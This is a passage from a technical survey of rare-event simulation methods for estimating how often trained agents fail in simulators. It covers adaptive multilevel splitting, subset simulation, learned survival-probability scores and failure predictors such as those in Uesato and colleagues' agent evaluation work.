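The early proofs of unbiasedness also relied on ideal assumptions. *Analysis of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2015) covers every k but requires exact resampling. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) removed that requirement. It shows that the estimate is unbiased for any discrete-time Markov chain, importance function, number of particles and k, provided the program handles ties correctly.

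This is not obvious, because the program chooses each threshold using the results of the runs. The proof relies on the choice using no information about what the survivors did after passing the threshold. Whether k particles have scores of z or less can be determined from each run up to its first state past z. From the first state past the threshold onwards, a survivor's future is therefore as random as its copy's. If the program discards K particles, each survivor accounts on average for N/(N − K) particles in the next round, itself included, and the factor 1 − K/N exactly compensates for this. The rest of the proof follows the argument for fixed thresholds.

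Ties are common in discrete time, even when the importance function is continuous. If a parent's first state past the threshold is also its highest, a copy restarted from that state may head straight back towards the goal and get exactly the same score. If that score is the next threshold, both must be discarded, even when k = 1. Bréhier and Lelièvre (2018), in *On a New Class of Score Functions to Estimate Tail Probabilities*, give the correct rule for k = 1, which is to discard all K particles tied for the lowest score, multiply the estimate by 1 − K/N, and restart from states strictly past the threshold. If all N particles tie short of failure, none survive to be copied and the estimate is zero.

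The corridor is an extreme case because its scores are whole numbers. About two thirds of episodes never get closer to failure than their starting position, 10, so they all tie for the lowest score. The correct rule discards them together and multiplies the estimate by about a third. The same happens at 9, 8 and so on, so the method sets a threshold at every position. With N particles the squared relative error is 20/N, so 2,000 particles give a relative error of 10%. That takes about 373,000 steps, compared with 489,000 for the five thresholds of the previous section, and nobody has to work out the thresholds first.

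Suppose a carelessly written program discards one tied particle per round, multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N each time, and restarts from states level with the threshold instead of past it. Each restart from position 10 has a one-in-three chance of getting closer to failure, so clearing the ties takes about 2N rounds. The program therefore multiplies the estimate by (1 − 1/N)²ᴺ, about 0.135, instead of 0.333. Over ten positions the errors compound to make the final estimate about 8,200 times too low, and using more particles does not help.

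Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues measured the effect in a less artificial case, a drifting particle simulated in fairly large time steps. The true probability was 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Over six million repetitions with 100 particles, the correct algorithm averaged 1.205 × 10⁻¹⁰. Two versions that always discarded exactly one particle averaged 6.05 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.4 × 10⁻¹², about half and a hundredth of the true value. With smaller time steps, ties become rarer and the bias shrinks.

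Walter offers corrections for programs that restart from states whose score equals the threshold. If the program spends r rounds at one score, the unbiased factor for that score is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + r). In the corridor, r is about 2N, so the factor is about 1/3, which is correct. Another of Walter's estimators breaks ties with an extra random number, which restores the ideal variance even when scores are discrete.

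Bréhier and Lelièvre emphasise that, because the estimator is unbiased, an engineer can run many small, independent copies of the whole algorithm on separate machines and average their estimates. The average converges to p even if N is small in each copy, though the estimate from a single run can still be far from p. Unbiasedness is harder to achieve for models defined in continuous time, and *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) explains why existing implementations generally lack it. Cérou and Guyader had already warned that overly large time steps can clip the process and bias the estimate. A policy that acts at fixed intervals in a step-by-step simulator avoids this difficulty if the aim is to estimate how often it fails in that simulator.

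### Relation to sequential Monte Carlo

Adaptive multilevel splitting is a sequential Monte Carlo method. Such methods advance a population of particles, weight them, and resample, copying particles with high weights and removing those with low weights. Most of them resample at successive times, but Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues show that splitting fits the same scheme if the importance function replaces time. Each particle runs until it passes the next threshold or reaches the goal. Its weight is 1 if it passes the threshold and 0 if it does not, and resampling replaces the particles of weight 0 with copies of those of weight 1.

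A standard method of this family would continue every particle from the threshold with new randomness, while adaptive multilevel splitting keeps the survivors' existing runs. The paper proves that the estimate has the same distribution either way, so keeping the runs only saves computation. Unbiased estimates of this kind are standard in sequential Monte Carlo, and the paper notes that its theorem is unsurprising from that point of view.

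### Changing the random inputs instead of restarting

Subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001 for engineering reliability, treats an entire episode as a function of one long vector of all its random inputs, such as gusts and sensor errors. The simulator takes this vector and returns a score, so it doesn't need to restart from a saved state in mid-episode.

The method starts with N random vectors, sets a threshold from their scores, and replaces the low-scoring vectors with duplicates of high-scoring ones. A duplicate would produce exactly the same episode as its original, so the method tries small random changes to it, as in the power-grid calculation of the previous section. It keeps a change only if the new score, from a complete new episode, is still past the threshold. Each attempted change is a Markov chain Monte Carlo move, and the rule for proposing and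 accepting changes preserves the distribution of random vectors past the threshold. After enough moves, the duplicate is nearly independent of its original.

The size of the changes needs tuning. Most large changes fail to stay past the threshold, so the duplicates do not move, while small changes leave the duplicates close to their originals. The moves also require many evaluations, each of which is a complete episode. Bernard and colleagues put the total at about t · N · log(N) · log(1/p), where t is the number of moves per stage. The ideal variance holds only in the limit of many moves.

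For a trained agent, the choice between restarting from saved states and changing the inputs depends mainly on the simulator. Changing the inputs suits a simulator that cannot save its state but lets the user set every random number. It also works when all the randomness enters at the beginning, where restarting is useless. In a long episode, though, a small change to an early input may alter everything that follows, so few proposals stay past the threshold. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) changes the inputs and uses adaptive thresholds. It also uses the score's gradient, which indicates how to change the inputs to raise the score, to help choose proposals.

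### Simulators with several accuracies

Many engineering models can run at several accuracies, and the coarse versions need much less computation than the fine ones. *A Multilevel Interacting Particle System Method for the estimation of Failure Probabilities* (Aylwin and Pinto, August 2026) uses particles to divide the work between these versions. The "levels" in the title are the accuracies, numbered from 0 (coarsest) to L (finest), not thresholds on the way to failure.

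The method starts from an identity that ordinary multilevel Monte Carlo also uses:

p_L = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) + … + (p_L − p_(L−1)),

where p₀ is the failure probability according to the coarsest model and p_L according to the finest. Each difference comes only from inputs on which two neighbouring models disagree about whether the system fails. If the models are reasonably accurate, those inputs lie close to the boundary between failure and success. Ordinary multilevel Monte Carlo nevertheless spreads its samples over all inputs, and most of them contribute zero.

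Aylwin and Pinto instead move particles into a band around the boundary, and the band narrows as the models become finer. At each level of accuracy, they keep the particles inside the band, duplicate them, and alter the duplicates with Markov chain moves, as in subset simulation. They calculate that level's correction by multiplying the average disagreement inside the band by the estimated probability of being in it. They estimate this probability as a product of fractions, as in splitting.

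How much computation this saves depends on how quickly the models become more accurate and how quickly the computation they need grows. In one test, each finer model had a quarter of the error of the one before it and took eight times as much computation to run. In theory, halving the error of the final estimate takes about 11 times the work with plain Monte Carlo, 5.7 times with ordinary multilevel Monte Carlo, and 4 times with the new method. The measured rates were close to these. An earlier adaptive method has similar or slightly better theoretical rates, but it finds fewer inputs near the boundary. In one comparison with equal computation, it found an average of 3.4 at the finest level, compared with 88 for the particle method.

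The failures in that test had probabilities of about 0.31 and 0.031, so they were not rare. The relative error was larger for the smaller probability, and Aylwin and Pinto leave rare events to future work. The method also requires a known limit on the error in each model's score for every input. Aylwin and Pinto met this condition for a constructed formula and for an equation for diffusion in an L-shaped region. It would be harder to meet with a neural policy, because a small numerical difference between a coarse and a fine simulator could make the policy brake in only one of them, and the two scores could then differ by any amount.

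## Using survival probability to decide where simulations go

Even with adaptive thresholds, the user has to supply the score. Position works perfectly in the corridor, but distance to a pedestrian gives a slow car and a fast one the same score when they are equally far away. The best possible score is the failure probability v(x), or equivalently the survival probability s(x) with lower values ranked higher.

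### Why v is the best importance function

Luck affects a splitting estimate in two ways: how many particles cross a threshold, and in which states they cross it. With one intermediate threshold, N starting particles and an unlimited number of copies, the two effects add up to

squared relative error = (1 − p₁)/(Np₁) + c²/(Np₁),

where p₁ is the chance of crossing the threshold and c is the standard deviation of v over the states where particles cross, divided by its mean. In Lagnoux and Lezaud's uneven threshold, c² is about 21.8, so the second term supplies 42.7/N of the total of 43.7/N.

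If the importance function is v, every state on a threshold has the same chance of failure, so c is zero and the second term disappears. The slow car then crosses each threshold much closer to the pedestrian than the fast car does. In a simulator with large time steps, c stays slightly above zero, because particles jump past the threshold and land in states with different values of v.

The same choice is best when the program sets its thresholds during the run. *Approximating committor functions* notes that, with many particles, adaptive multilevel splitting has the smallest variance when it scores them by the committor, which is the chemists' name for v. The adaptive method uses only the order of the scores, so v, log v and −s work equally well.

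This advice is circular, since v at the starting state is the number the engineer wants to estimate. But a rough approximation of v still helps, because the importance function affects only the variance of a splitting estimate, not its expected value.

Suppose a network's estimate of v is ten times too high in every state short of failure. Its output at the starting state would be wrong by a factor of ten, but using it as the score in adaptive splitting would do no harm, because it still ranks the states correctly. Ranking errors are more harmful because they raise the variance. In bad cases, most single estimates come out far too low, as in the two-queue problem.

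### Thresholds in survival probability

Suppose every state on one threshold has failure probability a, and every state on the next has failure probability b. A particle must cross the second threshold to fail, so a equals the chance of crossing it times b. The chance of crossing is therefore a/b. For the corridor's five thresholds, this gives:

| Position | s | v (approximate) | Chance of arriving from the row above |
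|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (start) | 0.99998 | 1/59,050 | |
| 8 | 0.99985 | 1/6,561 | 1/9 |
| 6 | 0.9986 | 1/729 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 0.988 | 1/81 | 1/9 |
| 2 | 0.889 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 0 (failure) | 0 | 1 | 1/9 |

The value of v at each threshold is 9 times its value at the one before, so the thresholds are evenly spaced in the logarithm of v. Their spacing is very uneven in s, where the first three stages together cover little more than 1% of the range.

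For each threshold to be crossed with probability q, the thresholds should be where the probability of failure, v, equals q, q², q³ and so on, counting back from failure until v drops below its value at the start. With q = 0.1, the survival probabilities at the thresholds are 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999.

Evenly spaced thresholds in s work badly. With thresholds at s = 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the first position in the corridor with s below 0.8 is position 1, where s is 0.667. The chance of getting there from position 10 is about 1 in 19,683, only three times the probability of failure. From position 1, a single step to failure crosses all the remaining thresholds at once.

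The exact size of the steps matters much less than their even spacing. With N simulations per stage, the squared relative error is m(1 − q)/(qN), where m = log p/log q is the number of stages. The total number of runs for a given accuracy is therefore proportional to m²(1 − q)/q. It is smallest when q is about 0.2, but q = 1/3 and q = 1/9 need only about 7% more runs. q = 1/100 needs three times the minimum.

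Gao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Answering Durability Prediction Queries*, tested splitting with evenly balanced stages. The answer to a durability query is the chance that a simulated quantity reaches some limit before a deadline. Their score was the current value divided by the limit. One of their simulators was a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step. They trained it on five years of Google's daily share prices, then asked how likely the simulated price was to reach 1,600 within 200 steps.

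To reach a relative error of 10%, plain Monte Carlo took 33.7 hours and 7.26 million simulation steps, and estimated the probability at 0.51%. Splitting took 3.9 hours and 0.80 million steps, and gave 0.45%. Errors of 10% in each estimate easily explain the difference. In theory, splitting saves more computation for rarer events, and this probability was not very small.

Gao and colleagues also tested how many copies to make and found that the best number was close to 3 across the queries they tried. For a queue that overflowed about 0.15% of the time, 3 copies worked best with five or six levels. That agrees with the theory, because six stages with a one-in-three chance each give an overall probability of 0.14%.

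The program places thresholds automatically. It starts with none and tries several positions for the first, using a short trial run at each to measure the variance and computing time. It keeps the position where variance multiplied by computing time is lowest. It then repeatedly divides the stage with the smallest chance of success in the same way, until another threshold no longer helps. The search took 10% to 30% of the total computation, but every trial run also produces an unbiased estimate, so not all of this was overhead.

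One of their experiments shows the effect of mishandling jumps. In an insurance model with occasional large jumps in value, plain Monte Carlo gave an average estimate of 2.2%. A simple splitting estimator that assumed no particle ever skips a level gave 1.1%, and a corrected version gave 2.1%. The fixed-threshold algorithm given earlier allows for such jumps.

### How many copies each state should get

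In the proof that splitting is unbiased, each particle has a value w · v(x), its weight times its failure probability. The estimate varies least when all particles have about the same value, because then no single particle can dominate the total. To keep the values about equal, the number of copies should be proportional to v(x). In the corridor, one unit of weight should be split among 9 particles at position 8, 81 at position 6 and 6,561 at position 2.

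When the thresholds follow v exactly, giving every crossing the same number of copies satisfies this rule. With a rougher score, states that cross the same threshold can have different failure probabilities, and the program can correct for this when it makes the copies. Suppose a slow car and a fast car of equal weight cross the same threshold, and a learned estimate puts their failure probabilities at 0.001 and 0.1. Out of 101 copies, the slow car should get 1 and the fast car 100. If a particle's share is only 0.2 of a copy, Russian roulette keeps it with probability 0.2 and multiplies its weight by 5 if it survives, so the estimate remains unbiased.

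This rule relies more on the learned v than thresholds do. If the estimate is 1,000 times too low in some dangerous state, the program will discard nearly every particle that arrives there, and the rare survivor will have a very large weight. Setting a minimum number of copies for every state limits this problem.

Weighted-ensemble methods, which come from molecular simulation, use a different rule. They pause all the particles at regular intervals and copy or merge them. Suppose particles with total weight W are in state x, and the program replaces them with n copies of weight W/n. Let σ(x) be the standard deviation of v at the next pause, for a particle now in x. The random moves before that pause add W²σ(x)²/n to the variance of the final estimate. If the total number of copies is fixed, the sum of these terms is smallest when

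n is proportional to W · σ(x).

So the copies go where the next move changes v most. In the corridor, each step either triples v or divides it by three, so σ(x) is about 1.15 · v(x) and the two rules agree.

The two rules disagree when danger is concentrated at particular moments. Suppose two cars each have a 1% chance of crashing. The first is about to enter a blind junction, where its v will jump to 0.5 with probability 0.02 and otherwise fall to zero, so σ is 0.07. The second is on an open road, and its v will still be between 0.009 and 0.011 at the next pause, so σ is at most 0.001. Copying in proportion to v gives both cars the same number of copies. The weighted-ensemble rule gives the first at least 70 times as many as the second, because the junction will largely determine whether it crashes. However, σ is harder to estimate than v because it depends on differences between uncertain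 numbers.

### Scores made by hand or from the model's structure

Most users start with a score that seems sensible. In *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees*, Budde, Biagi and colleagues (2019) illustrate the idea with a coin that has a 1 in 80 chance of landing heads, where the rare event is getting at least three heads in eight flips. They mention two possible scores: the number of heads so far, and that number multiplied by the number of flips left.

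This problem is small enough to check both scores against v, and both rank some states wrongly. The first score is 1 after one head, whether seven flips are left or two, but the chance of success is about 1 in 318 with seven left and 1 in 6,400 with two. The second score separates those states, but it gives 7 to one head with seven flips left and only 2 to two heads with one flip left. The state with two heads is about four times as likely to succeed, with a chance of 1 in 80.

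Budde and colleagues derive the score automatically from a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to describe how the failures of parts combine to make the whole system fail. A neural policy has no such diagram. For systems that have one, their program builds a score for each part of the tree and combines these scores up to the top. With equal computing time, it gave the narrowest confidence intervals for the most reliable version of every system they tested.

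Scores of this kind can also go wrong by ignoring time. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs on mains power with a backup battery. The system fails if the mains cuts out while the battery is waiting for repair. Each battery lasts between 9.8 and 12 time units, repairs take at most 0.1, and the mains lasts at most 20. On the shortest route to failure, the battery has to fail twice near its minimum lifetime, and the mains once near its maximum, just after the second battery failure. A score based only on which parts have failed gives the same value to every state in which both are working, however much time each has left.

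Their method searches backwards from failure and records which combinations of remaining times can lead to it in one event, two events and so on. The score of a state is higher when fewer events separate it from failure. They tested the method on four components that must fail in a particular order, where the shortest route to failure takes ten events. From 318 million plain simulations over 30 hours, they put the true probability at about 5.24 × 10⁻⁷. In 30 minutes, the methods gave these estimates and 95% margins:

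| Method | Runs | Estimate (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 5,445,630 | 1.8 ± 3.6 |
| Splitting, score without time | 320,736 | 7.1 ± 7.0 |
| Splitting, time-sensitive score, 10 events back | 334,507 | 4.3 ± 1.4 |
| Splitting, time-sensitive score, 22 events back | 151,576 | 11 ± 4.6 |

The time-sensitive score reduced the margin to a fifth of its size under the score without time. Searching back further than ten events made the results worse, because the program used computation on levels that didn't affect the result, and the interval did not contain the true value. When every method had only 50,000 runs, plain Monte Carlo and the score without time produced no failures at all. Dengler and colleagues say that they designed the example to exaggerate the importance of the timers, so gains elsewhere may be smaller. For trained agents with a time limit, the score also needs the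 remaining time as an input, because a car that must still pass three junctions before time runs out has a different v from a car in the same place with one second left.

### Learning v one step at a time

The obvious way to learn v takes as much computation as plain Monte Carlo when failures are rare, because it uses the same method. It runs many episodes from each of a large set of states, records the fraction that fail, and fits a network to the results.

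Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, learns from single steps instead. It uses the equation for s, in which s(x) equals the expected s of the next state. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, apply it to robots with a fixed policy:

1. Run the policy from randomly chosen states, and store each state x with the state y that followed it.
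2. Give x a target of 0 if it is a failure, 1 if it is the goal, and otherwise the network's current estimate of s(y).
3. Adjust the network to bring its estimate of s(x) closer to the target.
4. Repeat over all the stored pairs until the network stops changing.

They compute the targets with a second, slowly updated copy of the network, which makes the training more stable.

The method helps with rare failures because no single episode has to go all the way from the start to failure. In the corridor, some training runs might begin at position 3 and fail, while others begin at position 6 and fall back to 3. The method combines information from both kinds of run, so it can assign position 10 a tiny failure probability even if no run from there failed. It needs starting states close to failure and runs of the finished policy. Logs from earlier in training can be misleading because they record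 the failures of a weaker agent.

Fontanari and colleagues checked their networks more carefully than most. For each of 1,000 test states, they ran 4,000 episodes and computed a 99.5% confidence interval for the true s. They could then tell whether s was above or below 0.99 for at least 95.5% of the states. One test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to travel forward without falling while random disturbances change its velocity. The learned function raised almost no false alarms there and, on average, missed fewer unsafe states than a method that assumes the worst possible disturbance at every step. Collecting the data and training the network took about eight and a half hours.

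However, classifying states correctly at the 0.99 threshold is not enough for a good importance function. Every corridor position from 5 upwards has a survival probability above 0.99. A network could classify all of them correctly and still give them the same score, so the score would not guide splitting for the first half of the way to failure. Checking the finer differences would take far more than 4,000 episodes per state, because 4,000 episodes from position 10 would have a 93% chance of showing no failure.

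The usual measure of training error, squared error, makes this worse. A network that outputs v = 0 at every position from 5 to 20 is off by at most 0.0041, which becomes negligible when squared. Training on the logarithm of v is better because confusing 1 in 1,000 with 1 in 100,000 then counts as a large error. *Approximating committor functions* compared the two methods on a standard two-dimensional test problem, and the logarithmic version had lower errors on every measure.

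The equation for v does not hold for log v. From position 5 in the corridor, v triples with probability 0.25 and falls to a third with probability 0.75, which leaves the average of v unchanged but lowers the average of log v by about 0.55 per step. One remedy is to average v over several possible next states before taking the logarithm, which leaves a bias that shrinks as the number of next states grows. *Approximating committor functions* instead derives an exact correction term for continuous random motion.

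### Letting splitting supply the training data

Learning v requires examples near failure, and splitting produces many of them. This suggests a loop in which each round of splitting supplies data for a better v, which then guides the next round.

Menesch, Taimre and Vaisman, in *Automated adaptive multilevel splitting*, first make the problem easier by increasing the random noise until the rare event becomes common. They run adaptive splitting with a simple score and fit a new score to the states that the particles visited. They then reduce the noise a little and repeat until they reach the original problem. In 2023 they tested this method on three kinds of random motion, in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions, with probabilities of roughly 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. When the event was rarest, the method generally did better than a score based on the distance to the target. The fitting step limited its performance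 in higher dimensions, and it had difficulty with the most irregular of the three problems.

*Approximating committor functions*, from July 2026, keeps the problem fixed and uses a neural network for v. It tests the loop on a particle that moves at random between two wells in a landscape. The easiest route has the shape of a Z, so a particle has to go backwards along the middle stroke before it can reach the far well. The loop needs to know only where the two wells are:

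1. Train a first network on 20 short runs that begin near the wells.
2. Run adaptive splitting in both directions, with 20 particles each way and the network's output as the score.
3. Cut all the resulting runs, successful or not, into pieces of 400 steps, and keep their splitting weights.
4. Retrain the network on all the pieces so far, and return to step 2 with the new score.

The loop stopped after four rounds, when the logarithms of the third and fourth networks' outputs agreed almost perfectly. By then the training set contained 60,000 pieces.

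The paper then compared three scores: progress along the straight line between the wells, the learned v, and a nearly exact v from a numerical solver that works only in a few dimensions. It tested each score in ten new splitting runs of 100 particles.

| Score | Estimated probability, with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Progress along a straight line | (0.34 ± 0.66) × 10⁻⁷ |
| Learned v | (4.41 ± 1.07) × 10⁻⁷ |
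| Nearly exact v | (5.58 ± 1.02) × 10⁻⁷ |

The straight-line score gave an estimate about 16 times too low, and the upper end of its interval was well below the true value. The learned score's interval overlaps the reference interval, and its margin is 24% of the estimate. The ideal variance formula for discarding one particle per round gives the same margin for ten runs of 100 particles, so an approximate v did about as well in this problem as a perfect one could. But a driving simulator has far more than two dimensions, and the paper leaves larger problems to later work.

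The estimates stay unbiased if the program finishes training the network before using it in a new splitting run with fresh random numbers, because the network then acts like any other importance function. Choosing which of several completed runs to trust based on their results would break this guarantee.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Committor Functions via Deep Adaptive Sampling on Rare Transition Paths*, generate their training states with a second network instead of by splitting. They train this network to produce states mostly where the current estimate of v changes fastest. The weighted-ensemble rule also favours such places, but it allocates simulations to them rather than training examples. The second network can generate impossible states, such as molecules whose atoms could never be arranged that way. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by generating states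 in a compressed description of the molecule. Splitting avoids it because it saves only states that a simulation has reached.

### Why a reward critic is a poor substitute

Many training algorithms produce a critic, a network that predicts the agent's future reward, which could serve as the importance function without extra training. But s is the value function for one particular reward, an undiscounted 1 for reaching the goal, and a critic trained on a different reward can rank states quite differently.

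Suppose a driving agent earns one point per metre and loses 100 points if it crashes. If its failure probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, its expected reward falls by about 0.1 points, the same as if it had travelled ten centimetres less. The critic therefore ranks states mainly by how far the car will travel, and may well rate a fast, dangerous state above a slow, safe one.

Discounting adds a second distortion. Most critics multiply future rewards by a constant for each step of delay, often 0.99. A crash 500 steps ahead then counts for 0.7% of an immediate one. Even with the right reward, a state from which the agent is certain to reach the goal in 100 steps scores about 0.37, roughly the same as one from which it has a 37% chance of doing so on the next step.

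Fontanari and colleagues make a similar objection to SQRL, an earlier method that trains a separate safety critic. SQRL estimates a discounted risk of failure, which is not a probability. It uses a discount because a robot that runs forever with some risk at every step will eventually fail from almost any state. Fontanari and colleagues also trained a critic on Hopper's failures alone, with no discount and no goal. It labelled every test state unsafe, including the 23.6% that were safe. Without a goal to supply a value of 1, s = 0 everywhere is a solution to the equation for s.

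That experiment concerns safety critics and does not measure how much a reward critic would slow down splitting. On a particular simulator, a critic might still work better than a poor hand-made score. A short trial of each, comparing variance per hour of computing as in Gao and colleagues' search, would show which works better there.

### Thresholds for copying, abandoning and accepting

A survival probability of 0.99 can be a threshold for several purposes, and a value that works well for one may be useless for another. In splitting, the threshold marks where to copy simulations, and a bad choice only wastes computation.

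Abandoning simulations at a threshold can bias the estimate. Suppose a program drops corridor episodes at position 15 and counts them as successes. This halves the average episode length and makes the estimate only 0.4% too low, because v(15) is 1/244 of v(10). If the program instead drops every episode whose survival probability exceeds 0.9999, it drops them all before the first step, since s at the start is 0.99998, and the estimate is zero. Without Russian roulette, abandoning episodes is safe only where v is far below the probability being estimated.

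*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of threshold for abandoning episodes. Its program searches for failures by generating episodes with a learned model of the simulator, which also predicts at each step how likely the episode is to end there. The program abandons an episode when its "survival probability" falls below a small value. Here the term means the chance that the episode is still running, whether or not the agent will reach its goal. This chance falls towards zero in safe episodes too, so it cannot replace s as an importance function.

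An acceptance threshold applies to the whole agent and should be based on the harm a failure would do. The engineer should compare it with a statistical estimate and its margin of error, not with a network's output. Fontanari and colleagues chose 0.99 partly because higher levels take many more episodes to check. An acceptance threshold of 0.99 for a car would allow 10,000 failures per million episodes.

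They also used 0.99 as the threshold for switching to a more cautious backup policy. In this test, Hopper had to travel six metres under a fast policy that had trained without disturbances. At each step, the program sampled 100 possible next states and averaged the backup policy's learned s over them. If the average fell below 0.99, the backup took control. The table gives the average success rates over 11 repetitions of 100 episodes.

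| Largest disturbance (m/s) | With backup | Without backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| 0.15 (as in training) | 97.2% | 90.8% |
| 0.20 | 91.0% | 83.1% |

The backup helped at every level, but success fell short of 99% at the two higher ones. At 0.15, the shortfall could be chance, since results varied by 4.2 percentage points between repetitions. At 0.20, it is too large to be chance, though the network had never trained on disturbances of that size. Fontanari and colleagues also attribute the shortfall to the fast policy taking the robot into states that were uncommon in the training data.

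Even an exact s would not have guaranteed 99% survival. The rule allows any step after which the backup would succeed at least 99% of the time on average. Suppose every step of the fast policy carries a 1% risk of an immediate fall and otherwise leads to a state from which the backup always succeeds. The average is then exactly 0.99, so the backup never takes over, and the robot has a 63% chance of falling within 100 steps. The engineer therefore has to estimate the survival probability of the combined policy separately before accepting it.

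## Learned agents become the thing tested, from 2008

Unlike a radiation shield or a queue, a trained agent has a long record of earlier failures from its training. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind used that record to decide where to test. An older approach, from 2008, did not use the record and instead made accidents more frequent in the simulator.

### Raising the rate of accidents

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, studied agents that occasionally suffer a serious accident from outside, such as a gust of wind that rolls a robot over or a broken cable in a telecommunications network. They assumed that the accident strikes with a small probability ε at each step, whatever the agent does. They also assumed that the engineer knows ε and can change it in the simulator, but cannot change anything else. The probabilities of the next state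 are then

(1 − ε) · f + ε · g,

where f describes ordinary steps, which depend on the agent's action, and g describes where an accident leads.

The simulator runs with an accident probability ε′ that is higher than the original probability ε. To correct for this, the program multiplies what it learns from each step by ε/ε′ if there was an accident and by (1 − ε)/(1 − ε′) if there was not. If ε is 0.001 and ε′ is 0.5, the weights are 0.002 and 1.998. Accidents happen 500 times as often, but each counts for one five-hundredth as much, so the averages stay correct. With these weights, temporal-difference learning converges to the same values as it would in the unaltered simulator.

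The program also adjusts ε′ as it learns, setting it in each state to the share of that state's value that comes from accidents. If accidents account for half of a state's value, they happen on half the steps taken from that state.

Frank and colleagues first tested the method on small random Markov chains with an accident probability of 0.001. Ordinary temporal-difference learning had larger errors even when they gave it 2,300 steps for every step of the new method. An older algorithm that could alter every probability in the simulator did hardly any better than the new one, which could alter only ε. They then evaluated a policy for building a network between ten North American cities, where each cable broke about once every 1,460 days. The new method made breaks more frequent in the simulation, about once every 54 days per cable, and its estimates settled much sooner than ordinary learning's.

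The method learns expected reward, so with a suitable reward it can learn v(x). It is restricted more by its assumption that accidents come from separate events that can be made more frequent in simulation. In the corridor, failure results from an unlucky series of ordinary steps, so there is no such event. The same is true of a driving policy that misjudges one unusual kind of bend, because the fault is in the policy and the engineer does not know in advance which bends to simulate more often.

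### Tests as long as training can miss failures

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) searched automatically for dangerous situations in two simulators. In Driving, based on the racing game TORCS, the agent steers around a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. In Humanoid, a body with 21 degrees of freedom starts from a random standing pose and fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres.

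The failure rates of the five agents trained for the Driving task ranged from one in 200 episodes to one in 2,700, with a median of one in 1,000. For the five Humanoid agents, they ranged from one in 60,000 to one in 180,000, with a median of one in 110,000.

Each Humanoid agent had trained for just under 300,000 episodes. In a test of 300,000 episodes, the median agent would have a 6.5% chance of never failing, and the most reliable agent would have a 19% chance. Most tests are much shorter than training. In a test of 10,000 episodes, the median agent would have a 91% chance of never failing.

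This also made it hard to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a Humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training. In a plain Monte Carlo evaluation, 36 of the 50 never failed, so there was no basis for choosing among those 36. The last version was not necessarily the most reliable, because reliability rose and fell during training.

### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

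Their solution is a network that estimates v(x) for each starting condition x, such as the shape of a track or the pose of the body. The finished agent fails too rarely to train it, since 300,000 episodes of the median Humanoid agent would supply only about three failures. Earlier versions of the agent failed much more often, and the training program had already run them:

1. During training, record each episode's starting condition and whether the agent failed. Also record how far training had progressed and how much random noise the program was adding to the agent's actions.
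2. Drop the early episodes, when the agent failed very often. Uesato and colleagues kept the last 150,000 for Driving and the last 200,000 for Humanoid.
3. Train a network to predict failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of noise.
4. Use it to score new starting conditions for the finished agent.

They use a simple model to explain why this could work. In the model, the failure probability is the difficulty of the starting condition multiplied by the weakness of the agent, so a version that fails 100 times as often provides 100 times as many examples of difficult starting conditions. The finished agent's weakness is hard to learn, but an error in it multiplies every prediction by the same factor, which does no more harm here than in a score for adaptive splitting.

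To search for a failure, the program draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and runs the agent only on the candidate with the highest predicted risk. It repeats this until the agent fails. Scoring a candidate takes far less computation than simulating it.

The table gives the results for finding one failure, as the median over the five agents, and for estimating the failure probability.

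| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, random starting conditions | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the probability, plain Monte Carlo | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the probability, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The median speed-up in finding failures was 198 times for Driving and 3,100 times for Humanoid. On Humanoid, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, or to about 76 minutes including training the predictor. Drawing ten times as many candidate poses reduced the 33 episodes to 11, so the poses the predictor scored highest were the most dangerous ones.

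### Correcting for the choice of starting conditions

An agent that starts only from difficult conditions fails far too often, so the fraction of failures no longer estimates p. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling. Writing f(x) for the predicted failure probability, their procedure is:

1. Draw a starting condition x in the ordinary way. Accept it with probability √f(x), and otherwise draw again.
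2. Run the agent from the accepted condition. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
3. After n runs, divide the total by n.
4. Multiply by the average of √f(x) over a large number of ordinary starting conditions, which needs no simulation.

If one condition is ten times as likely to be accepted as another, a failure under it counts for a tenth as much. The estimate is therefore unbiased as long as the predictor never outputs zero where failure is possible, and a poor predictor only increases the variance.

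Choosing conditions in proportion to the square root of f gives a more precise estimate than choosing them in proportion to f itself. Suppose 1% of tracks are hard, with a failure probability of 1 in 100, and the rest are easy, with a failure probability of 1 in a million. The square roots are 0.1 and 0.001, so about half the runs go to each kind of track, and the estimate needs about 26 times fewer runs than plain Monte Carlo. Choosing in proportion to f would send 99% of the runs to the hard tracks, but the variance would be the same as for plain Monte Carlo, because the very rare failures on easy tracks would each count 10,000 times as much as a failure on a hard track.

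The weighted-ensemble rule from the previous section leads to the same choice. It allocates runs in proportion to the standard deviation of what happens next. Here each run continues to the end of the episode and its outcome is 1 or 0, so the standard deviation is close to √v when v is small.

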